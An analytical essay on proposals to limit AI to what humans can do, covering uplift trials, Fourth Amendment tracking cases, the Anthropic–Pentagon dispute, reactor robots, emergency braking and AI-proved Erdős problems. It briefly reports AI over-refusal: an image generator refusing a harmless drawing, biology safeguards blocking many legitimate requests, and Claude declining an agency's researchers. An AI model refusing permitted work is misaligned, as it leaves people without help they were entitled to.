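The conditions of 2021 get harder to recreate every year. Search engines now show AI-written answers, many web pages contain AI-written text, and students who started university recently may never have done research without a chatbot. Even if a tester blocked chatbots, volunteers who have learned nothing from them would be very hard to find.

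SB 53's exclusion has no such date. It doesn't count AI models as sources, but someone could post a model's answer on a website, and a developer might then argue that the information is publicly available elsewhere. The exclusion could therefore cover more information as people publish more AI-written text.

Competition can also weaken a fixed baseline. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The threshold would still refer to 2021, but the safeguards required when a model crosses it would depend on what other AI is available.

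The 2021 date may not last. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect the abilities of future models.

A more recent proposal from OpenAI would let the baseline rise. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company called in November 2026 for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said these limits could increase as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. A rising limit is sensible if the aim is to keep people in control, because better-equipped people can probably supervise more capable machines, but it would be a poor way to prevent misuse. If new tools made everyone better at building weapons, a baseline that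 rose with human ability would permit AI to give even more help.

### How much does AI help a novice?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Hong and colleagues did this in a laboratory with 153 novices, randomly assigning them to use either AI models or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of biology tasks that resemble steps in working with viruses.

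About four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five of those without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The results for individual tasks are a little more informative, because many more people completed one task than completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.6. AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial can't rule out that it made no difference or hindered them.

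The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. It is reasonable evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers that summer, but weak evidence about newer models' abilities. Its baseline differed from OpenAI's because the people without AI could use the internet as it was in 2025.

The people without AI had the internet and still almost all failed, so a task can be beyond an ordinary person's reach even when the information is public. A regulator applying the limit who assumed people could do anything described in a library would greatly overestimate them. The limit would forbid AI from doing this laboratory work if the reference human were a novice who had to succeed nine times in ten, but it would permit AI to do most of the work, including for a novice, if the reference human were a trained virologist.

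Trials like this are too slow to run for every model. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview's success rate on the 20-hour attack doubled between two versions, and a company may produce several versions while a laboratory is recruiting volunteers. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests and uses laboratory studies as additional evidence. When the tests are inconclusive, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. For severe harms, this is a better default than the patent office's, which gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

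### A human baseline plus a list of harms

Lawmakers could keep the human-capability limit and add a list of forbidden uses. AI would then be allowed to do a task only if people could do it and it was not on the list. Companies already have such lists. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's updated usage policy, which took effect in November 2026, addresses weapons, deception and surveillance systems. A ban on deception would cover the swindler's letter, and a ban on mass surveillance would cover a harm made up of small acts that any person could do.

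The table shows what happens to four tasks under different combinations, assuming that the reference human is a trained professional with 40 hours and that the law defines the protein task strictly as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

| Task | Forbid if beyond human reach | Forbid if on the list | Forbid if either | Forbid if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about a boiler | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
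| 20-hour network attack | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Predicting a protein's shape | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Designing a weapon no expert could design | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The combined rule in the fourth column, "forbid if either", stops both dangerous uses, but so does the list alone. The human baseline adds only a ban on predicting protein shapes. The last column resembles an uplift threshold, except that its baseline is a professional. If the baseline were a novice, it would also forbid the network attack and still permit the protein prediction, which is roughly why companies measure uplift to novices.

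One argument for keeping the human baseline anyway is that it would stop AI from doing unfamiliar things until someone had considered them, whereas a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, mention drug-discovery algorithms that can also identify new toxins. Before anyone pointed this out, a lawmaker could easily have left those algorithms off a list of dangerous AI. A strict human baseline might have caught them, since no chemist can assess thousands of molecules by thought alone.

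But the limit would also have stopped the search for drugs. Most known tasks that people cannot do, and that no list of harms includes, are useful, such as forecasting the weather or working where no person could survive. Forbidding all of them as a backstop against an occasional unforeseen danger does not seem worthwhile. A general clause covering any severe harm, whether or not the list names it, would be better targeted, provided that someone tests new systems for such harms.

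Anderljung and Hazell compare how much a restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use. They argue that restricting an AI capability is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to restrict it. A limit on help with biological weapons can meet all three conditions. The human-capability limit fails the third, because whether people can do a task has little to do with whether the task is harmful.

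Lists can also block harmless requests, because a filter has to infer the user's intent from the request. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The problem is more serious in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon.

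A human baseline could be useful here as an exception to the list, which is roughly how SB 53 treats public information. If every undergraduate textbook explains how a virus enters a cell, refusing to explain it inconveniences many students without protecting anyone. The exception would have to cover only single pieces of information, because a model that gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and works out why the user's experiment failed is giving help that no textbook can. OpenAI similarly puts collecting public information within one field in its lowest tier of weapons risk, and help comparable to talking to an expert in the next tier.

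That leaves professionals who need what the list forbids. OpenAI lists restricting access to trusted users among its possible safeguards, so a company could let its model answer questions from a vaccine laboratory that it would refuse from strangers. This resembles a user-relative baseline in that people who already have the skill get the help, but skill alone can't be the test, because the scientists whom Anthropic blocked had it too. A company would have to check where applicants work and what they intend to do, which a test of their ability would not reveal.

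## Is a task still within human reach when a machine does it a million times?

A detective can follow a car across town in an afternoon. No police force could follow every car in the country for a month, even though the job consists only of following cars. A human-capability limit would let a machine do this if it applied to each car separately, but not if it applied to the whole job. The same choice determined how many multiplications AI could do in a batch, but it matters more here because extra arithmetic is harmless, while a machine that follows everyone could do a great deal of harm.

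American courts have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1980s. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that people can reasonably expect. Watching what anyone could see from the street is not a search. When police use a new device, judges therefore tend to ask what officers could have learned without it, much as someone applying a human-capability limit to AI would ask what people could do without AI.

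### From a beeper to phone records

Justice Elena Kagan retells most of this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest case in the series. It begins with *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform and followed the car that carried it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court decided this was not a search. It treated the beeper as an aid to the officers' ordinary senses, because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by. The human baseline was a hypothetical officer driving behind the car, since the real officers had lost sight of it on the way.

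Knotts warned that this reasoning would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that different principles might apply if technology ever made that possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to check what was inside a private home was a search, because an officer on a public road could not have seen through the walls.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) also concerned a home. Police had pointed a thermal imager at it to detect heat coming from inside, and the Court called this a search. The Court's baseline was what someone could learn about the inside of a home without entering it, using only technology in general public use. That baseline rises as products spread, as would a limit on AI set by what a human could do with last year's AI. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a judge who took "general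 public use" literally might decide the same case differently today. Yet the Court also said that it wanted to preserve the privacy people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment in 1791. That baseline is fixed, so the gap between the two will grow as new technology spreads.

In these three cases the Court asked what kind of thing an officer could perceive. *United States v. Jones* (2012) raised the question of how much an officer could perceive. Police had attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and recorded its movements on public roads for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but the majority opinion relied on the fact that police had physically attached the device. Five justices, in two concurring opinions, said that tracking Jones for that long invaded his privacy whether or not anyone touched the car.

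Justice Samuel Alito's concurrence in United States v. Jones took as its baseline what a police force would do in practice. An officer could have seen any single turn that Jones made, but following him for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could justify. Alito therefore considered the effort required for the full four weeks. He did not say how many days were too many, but he wrote that police had "surely" crossed the line before the fourth week ended.

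In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies ordered a phone company to hand over a week of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The records logged his position about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It compared them with the little that police could once reconstruct about someone's past movements.

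Police couldn't have closed that gap with any amount of effort after the crime, because they can't go back and follow a suspect through the previous month. To have the same information, they would have had to follow everybody in advance, in case one of them later became a suspect.

### What four weeks of tracking cost

Alito gave no figures for the effort he described, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) gives some. The title comes from Alito's joke that in the eighteenth century only a very small and patient constable, hidden in the suspect's coach, could have done the job.

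They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour. To follow a car without being noticed, agents surround it with five cars, so that one is always in position whichever way the suspect turns. Each car has one agent and costs about $5 an hour to run. Four weeks of this costs

5 × ($50 + $5) × 24 hours × 28 days = $184,800

With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it, and the tracking company charges about $40 a month:

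4 × $50 + $40 = $240

The cars cost 770 times as much. A beeper costs $70,760, which is in between, because two agents still have to follow the suspect by car day and night.

The number of agents needed matters as much as the cost. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when the Court decided *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many suspects by car, with five agents per suspect, would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed, even if every agent worked around the clock. If agents worked 50 hours a week, each suspect would require about 17 agents, and 3,000 suspects would require about 50,000.

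Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb based on these costs. Using a new technique should count as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Tracking someone with five cars costs only 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, while using a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as using GPS, so the rule fits the outcomes of both *Knotts* and *Jones*. They draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that high costs can protect people much as a legal right does. When a technology removes that protection, the law may need to replace it.

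The obvious objection is that the rule penalises the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they oppose radical increases in police power without new legal limits, not efficiency itself. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that they compare each technique with the previous generation of technology. Three successive devices that each cut the cost of tracking by a factor of five would never trigger the rule, although together they would make tracking 125 times cheaper. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, described in the previous section, avoids this problem.

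### Why the Court refused to count hours

After *Carpenter*, the government could still argue that police were free to look at a small amount of location data. The Court rejected that argument in *Chatrie* in June 2026.

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The data came from a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

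The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone's life, and pointed out that the officers in *Knotts* had followed a car for hours. Kagan answered that even one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private. She also argued that the size of an intrusion has never decided whether it is a search, so an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

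A free allowance of hours would also be easy to abuse. Kagan asks in a footnote whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether the allowance would double if federal and state police both investigated the crime. Companies under a human-capability limit could split up their requests in the same way.

The Court still used a human baseline, since Kagan stressed that officers of an earlier age could never have watched any number of people in any number of places. But she applied it to the whole database the police could draw on, and because that was far beyond human reach, the size of the request didn't matter. Getting two hours of Chatrie's phone's movements was a search, even though a detective could have followed him for two hours without a warrant. This is closer to a limit on systems than on tasks, because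 the Court looked at what the technology let the police do, not just what they did.

Three justices dissented, including Alito, who thought two hours was too short. Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that Alito also complained the opinion would not affect the outcome for Chatrie by "one iota". The police had a warrant, and the Court left the appeals court to decide whether it was valid. Google has since moved this data onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such requests. The ruling may matter more for other technologies. Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, quotes the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who thinks that networks of street cameras create the same problem and that people could use *Chatrie* to argue for warrants there too.

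None of these rulings bans a technology, and police who want to use one can explain why to a judge. A human-capability limit either allows a use or forbids it, with no way to request an exception, so an error in how it counts repeated tasks would do more damage.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of studying the data that a tracking device collects. In 2014 that cost was still an obstacle to watching a whole population, because people had to read all the data. AI removes much of that cost. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be impractical and is now trivial.

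Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, disagreed over this. In January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

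Anthropic's chief executive explained the second refusal in February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He points out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, and an official may lawfully read it. AI could combine these records into a full picture of any person's life, for a very large number of people. Amodei argues that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

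The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. If Parnell meant tapping phones without a warrant, he and Amodei agree. But his statement doesn't settle whether combining records the government has bought would count, and a contract for all lawful purposes would allow that wherever the law does. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that no federal law limits what the government can do with data it buys, and that as of early March, OpenAI's agreement with the department did not explicitly forbid such analysis. *Chatrie* came later and concerned records that police had demanded from a company, so it doesn't directly answer the question about purchased records.

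The department also had an argument that did not depend on surveillance. A military that relies on a supplier's software needs to know that the software will work during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company makes this uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

In late February and early March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's written justification "slim". The judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.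 She found that the designation was invalid under one statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this statute the department needed only a reasonable concern and did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The court relied on the government's evidence that Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

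The department can therefore keep Anthropic out of its supply chain for now. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

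Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither decides whether the government may use AI to combine records it has bought. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress should write the privacy rules, because people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company.

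### Does adding up the effort repair the limit?

Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to compile one person's profile from purchased records. A human-capability limit with an effort bound of 40 hours would permit AI to make that profile. If the law judged each profile separately, it would also permit AI to make one for each of about 330 million Americans, which would take 1.3 million analysts a year. If the law instead added up the hours across profiles, the AI would reach the limit after five.

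It would also stop much else. The table applies the same 40-hour bound to four jobs. It assumes that a person needs five seconds to recognise a spam email and that an email provider handles a billion messages a day.

| Job | Human time per item | Human time for the whole job | Items judged separately | Whole job judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a day's email for spam | 5 seconds | 1.4 million hours | permitted | forbidden |
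| Translating 40,000 pages of Dutch letters | 48 minutes | 32,000 hours | permitted | forbidden |
| Profiling 330 million people | 8 hours | 2.6 billion hours | permitted | forbidden |
| Profiling one former partner | 8 hours | 8 hours | permitted | permitted |

If the rule judges the whole job rather than each small task, it forbids mass surveillance, but it also forbids spam filters and using AI to search a historian's archive, which harm almost no one. It still lets a stalker use AI to track down everything about a former partner, because a determined person could do that in a day.

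Raising the bound would not solve this. A bound just high enough for the archive would let an agency profile 4,000 people, enough to cover everyone at a fair-sized political rally. A bound high enough for a single day of spam filtering would allow about 174,000 profiles.

The law could instead add up the effort spent on each person whose data the machine handles. Filtering spam for someone who receives 100 emails a day would count as about eight minutes, and building a profile of someone as eight hours, so a limit of one hour per person would allow the filtering and block the profile. But it would also stop a hospital from having AI read a patient's long medical file, which might take a doctor a whole day. And it probably wouldn't stop an agency that only wanted to know who had attended a rally, since finding out would take well under an hour per person.

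Spam filters and surveillance programs both read enormous numbers of private messages, and a person would take about as long to read each message in either case. A rule based on human effort would therefore treat them alike, however that effort is counted. But a spam filter serves the people who receive the mail and needs to keep very little about them, while a surveillance program keeps what it finds for someone else to use against them.

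Total effort is a more useful measure in a law specifically about surveillance. The Fourth Amendment applies only to government searches and seizures, so a test based on cost can be fairly crude there without affecting translators. Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten would be absurd as a rule for all AI, because a machine that translates a page for a few cents would fail the test on its first page if a human translator charges $40. The same test makes reasonable sense for an agency that compiles profiles. If an analyst spends eight hours on a profile at $50 an hour, it costs $400. An AI system that made one for $4 would be a hundred times cheaper, and a law could require a judge's approval before the agency used it. The judge could approve profiles of the suspects in a fraud case, but approval for a whole population would be much harder to get, because a warrant has to describe a particular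 search and be supported by good reason.

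## What would happen to work that is dangerous or impossible for people?

A limit applied to the whole job stops a government from using AI to watch everyone, because no police force could do that by hand. It also stops AI from doing much harmless work that people can't do. Some of this work would injure any person who tried it, some needs faster reactions than people have, and some has been tried by people who all failed. The limit is over-inclusive here in Schuett's sense, because it forbids work that its purpose gives no reason to forbid.

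### Inside the Fukushima reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 880 tons of hazardous material remain inside, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). A year after the accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, measured about 73 sieverts an hour inside the containment vessel of the No. 2 reactor. (Sieverts measure radiation dose by its harm to the body.) Japan generally limits nuclear workers to 0.05 sieverts in a year. At the rate TEPCO measured, a worker would reach that limit in two and a half seconds. In a little over three minutes the worker would receive four sieverts, a dose that kills roughly half of people who aren't treated.

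Radiation varies widely from spot to spot, and some of the material has since decayed, but people still can't go in. In March 2026, operators flew drones about 13 centimetres across through the No. 3 reactor and filmed a large hole in the bottom of the vessel that had held the core, as 24tv.ua's *У зруйнований реактор Фукусіми вперше запустили дрон* describes. In October, TEPCO put a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor to take pictures and cut away rails and cables with water jets. TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams of debris so far, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), or about a billionth of the total.

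People remotely operate the robot arm designed to retrieve debris at the Fukushima nuclear plant, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026), so a limit on AI would not affect it, just as it would not affect a crane.

AI may soon control some of these machines. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a report that Japan's government and TEPCO plan to use robots steered autonomously by AI to help decommission the Fukushima nuclear plant. They intend to set up a consortium in 2026 to discuss how to do this. The candidates include drones that survey the buildings and robotic arms that cut up and remove pipes.

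Whether the limit would let AI clear debris from a reactor depends on which tools the baseline gives the human. A person can steer a robotic arm through the reactor with a joystick and a camera, so AI would be allowed to steer it too if remote-controlled machines count as tools. If they don't count, the limit would forbid AI to pick up debris that anyone could pick up with tongs in a safe place. Counting them seems more sensible, but AI could still do only what an operator could do from outside. An autonomous robot would be most useful where an operator loses control, for instance where thick concrete blocks the signal.

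### Braking before the driver can

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't done so or has braked too gently. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is how hard it brakes. Drivers take about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds on average to react to a hazard, according to *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*, and road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds to be safe.

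Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) and can slow by seven metres a second every second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 20 metres before braking and 13 metres while braking, so the car stops after 33 metres. With an automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car stops after 17 metres. If a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead, the driver hits her at about 24 miles an hour, while the automatic system stops the car eight metres short of her.

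A limit that counts the time available as part of the task would let an AI brake for a child 35 metres away, because an attentive driver could stop in time, but would not let it save a child 25 metres away, because the driver could not. A carmaker could comply by adding a delay to match human reaction time, and the car would then hit the child at the same speed as the driver would have.

Automatic emergency braking would keep some of its benefit under a human-capability limit, because many drivers who crash could have stopped if they had been looking at the road. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, published in 2024 by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates that requiring the technology would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. How many of those lives would still be saved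 under the limit depends on how many of the drivers had time to react.

The 2024 rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to fit systems that meet its standard. A trade group for carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The public can still comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. The agency's preliminary tests found that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency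 Braking Tech in New Cars* that a road safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it has to work.

A carmaker might also argue that its brakes don't use AI. A simple system can compare radar readings with a fixed threshold, while a more advanced one uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. If only the neural network counted as AI, the limit would slow down only the system that is better at recognising pedestrians.

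### Work that nobody has managed

In 2022, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 by experiment over about half a century. If each protein took one scientist a year, 200 million would take a million scientists 200 years. A generous limit might let AI find the shape of one protein, since a laboratory could do so too, but it would forbid the whole collection if the work counted as one job. Some of the predictions are wrong, and AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score to show biologists which parts to doubt.

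Mathematics has problems that people have not yet solved. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those catalogued on a website run by Thomas Bloom were still open in August 2026, when Epoch AI built a test from them. Bloom picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that five AI models each tried every problem once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

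Astra did better with larger budgets, solving five of the 68 problems over further attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 in total, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

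A regulator applying a human-capability limit couldn't tell in advance whether people could solve a problem like this. No one had solved it in 95 years, which suggests that it was beyond human reach, but people may not have tried the right idea. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten, and needed only small changes to well-known methods. People could probably have solved those with modest effort. The regulator would know which kind of problem it was only after someone had solved it, when permission to use AI would be of little use.

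### Is the loss worth accepting?

An emergency braking system can only slow a car, so it poses no threat to human control, and neither does AlphaFold. Forbidding them would lead to deaths and lost knowledge without making anyone safer from a powerful AI. Someone who wants AI kept under human control could still accept these losses, but that would be hard to defend.

The argument for a limit is stronger for Astra. A general model that solves problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades may also be able to do harmful things that people can't, and keeping such models off the market would at least reduce that risk. But the benefit would come from restricting a model that people have reason to worry about, since the proofs themselves are harmless.

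Lawmakers could try to change the limit to permit harmless work. The table applies three possible changes to the examples above. It assumes that the baseline human has no remote-controlled machines, that the protein task is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and that braking must happen within the time available.

| Task | As written | Ask whether people could do it if it were safe | Exempt narrow systems | Ask whether people can check each result |
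|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI picks up reactor debris | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| AI brakes faster than a driver could | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted, but slow to check |
| Astra proves an open conjecture | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

### If the work were safe

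The test of whether a person could do the task if it were safe works well for radiation. Without the radiation, a worker could walk into the reactor building and pick up debris. The same test would permit AI to work in burning buildings and on the sea floor.

Ignoring the danger to workers wouldn't be enough even at Fukushima. TEPCO's robotic arm is 22 metres long and moves through narrow passages, and the drones flew between pieces of wreckage. A person of normal size couldn't follow them even if the place were perfectly safe, so the law would also have to assume that the person could fit. To permit automatic emergency braking, it would have to assume that the driver had an extra second. With enough extra time, a person could carry out any program on paper, so a law that allowed such assumptions freely would forbid nothing. It would have to list which human limits to ignore, and "danger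 to the worker" is about the only one with a clear boundary.

A rule that ignores danger would also allow AI to do some harmful things that people avoid for fear of injury. For example, it would let an AI attack a well-guarded building, because a person could do so if nobody fought back.

### Exempting narrow systems

An exemption for systems that do only one kind of task would permit the brakes, AlphaFold and probably the robot. Most proposed bans on superintelligence make a similar distinction. A regulator could write the exemption as a list of named uses, which Schuett thinks the law can define precisely. But each new invention would not be exempt until someone added it to the list.

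Mathematicians would lose the most. All five models in Epoch AI's test are general ones that can also do everyday tasks such as writing letters, so none would qualify. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a narrower tool, a proof-searching agent that resolved nine of 353 statements based on Erdős problems. Nobody had chosen those statements for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show that a narrow tool could do what Astra did.

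A company could also sell Astra inside a product that accepts only mathematical conjectures and returns only proofs. If the law applied to the product, it would count as narrow, and any company could get around the limit by selling a general model as a hundred separate products. If the law applied to the underlying model, the product would be illegal even though it only did mathematics. A robot at Fukushima built on a general model would raise the same question.

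The exemption also removes any limit on how far a narrow system may exceed human ability. That is reasonable for an automatic brake, but the exemption would also cover drug-discovery software that can identify new toxins.

### Checking instead of doing

The remaining repair would let AI do a task if people can check the result with reasonable effort, even if they couldn't have produced it. For example, it takes trial and error to find the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, but a person can check that it works just by adding up the 15 possible selections and seeing that no total appears twice.

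Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it. If a proof has 50 steps and ten moves look reasonable at each step, trying every combination would mean working through 10⁵⁰ sequences, while checking the finished proof means reading 50 steps. Mathematicians don't search blindly, so this example exaggerates the difference, but it explains why someone can follow in an afternoon a proof that took years to find.

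Checking an ordinary written proof is still hard work. In one project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 solutions written by AI systems, with two or three referees for each. Epoch AI avoided this work by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the axioms by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Another program confirms that the AI has proved exactly the statement it received, without adding an assumption or redefining a term to make the statement trivial.

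The proof can then be longer than anyone would read. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Reading all of it at 300 lines an hour would take a person 4,000 hours, but they only have to read the statement at the top, which is usually short. So "people can check it" here means that they can check it with a computer, although the checking program needs no AI.

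A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the actual problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in its report on ten earlier OpenAI results. The agent that worked through the 353 statements ran into this with a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. Density can mean several things, and the kernel could not determine which one Erdős meant. The agent disproved the conjecture on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

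### Forecasts and large programs

A long-range forecast has nothing comparable to check. If an AI system predicts whether a country will be at war in 30 years, people can examine its data and arithmetic, but they can't tell whether the prediction is right until the 30 years have passed. Even then, one result is weak evidence of skill, because a coin toss would also be right half the time. Telling a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing takes about 40 independent forecasts. Daily weather forecasts would supply that many in six weeks, but 30-year forecasts would take 30 years if the system made all 40 at once, and 1,200 years if it made them one after another. Testing the system on past events would be quicker, but its training data may have included the outcomes.

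A large computer program is difficult to check for a different reason. Most programs have no short, complete statement of what they must achieve, as the Lean proof does, even if they have no more lines than the proof and a computer can run them as easily. A programmer can write such a statement for a routine that sorts a list: the output must contain the same items in increasing order. But nobody can write a complete statement of what a bank's software should do, which includes keeping out intruders who use methods that no one has thought of yet.

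Tests help, but they cover only the cases that someone tries. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs. Reading all the code is slow, and reading only part of it may miss the line that matters. If one line in a million-line program lets an attacker in, reviewers who read a random 1% of the lines have a 1% chance of seeing it.

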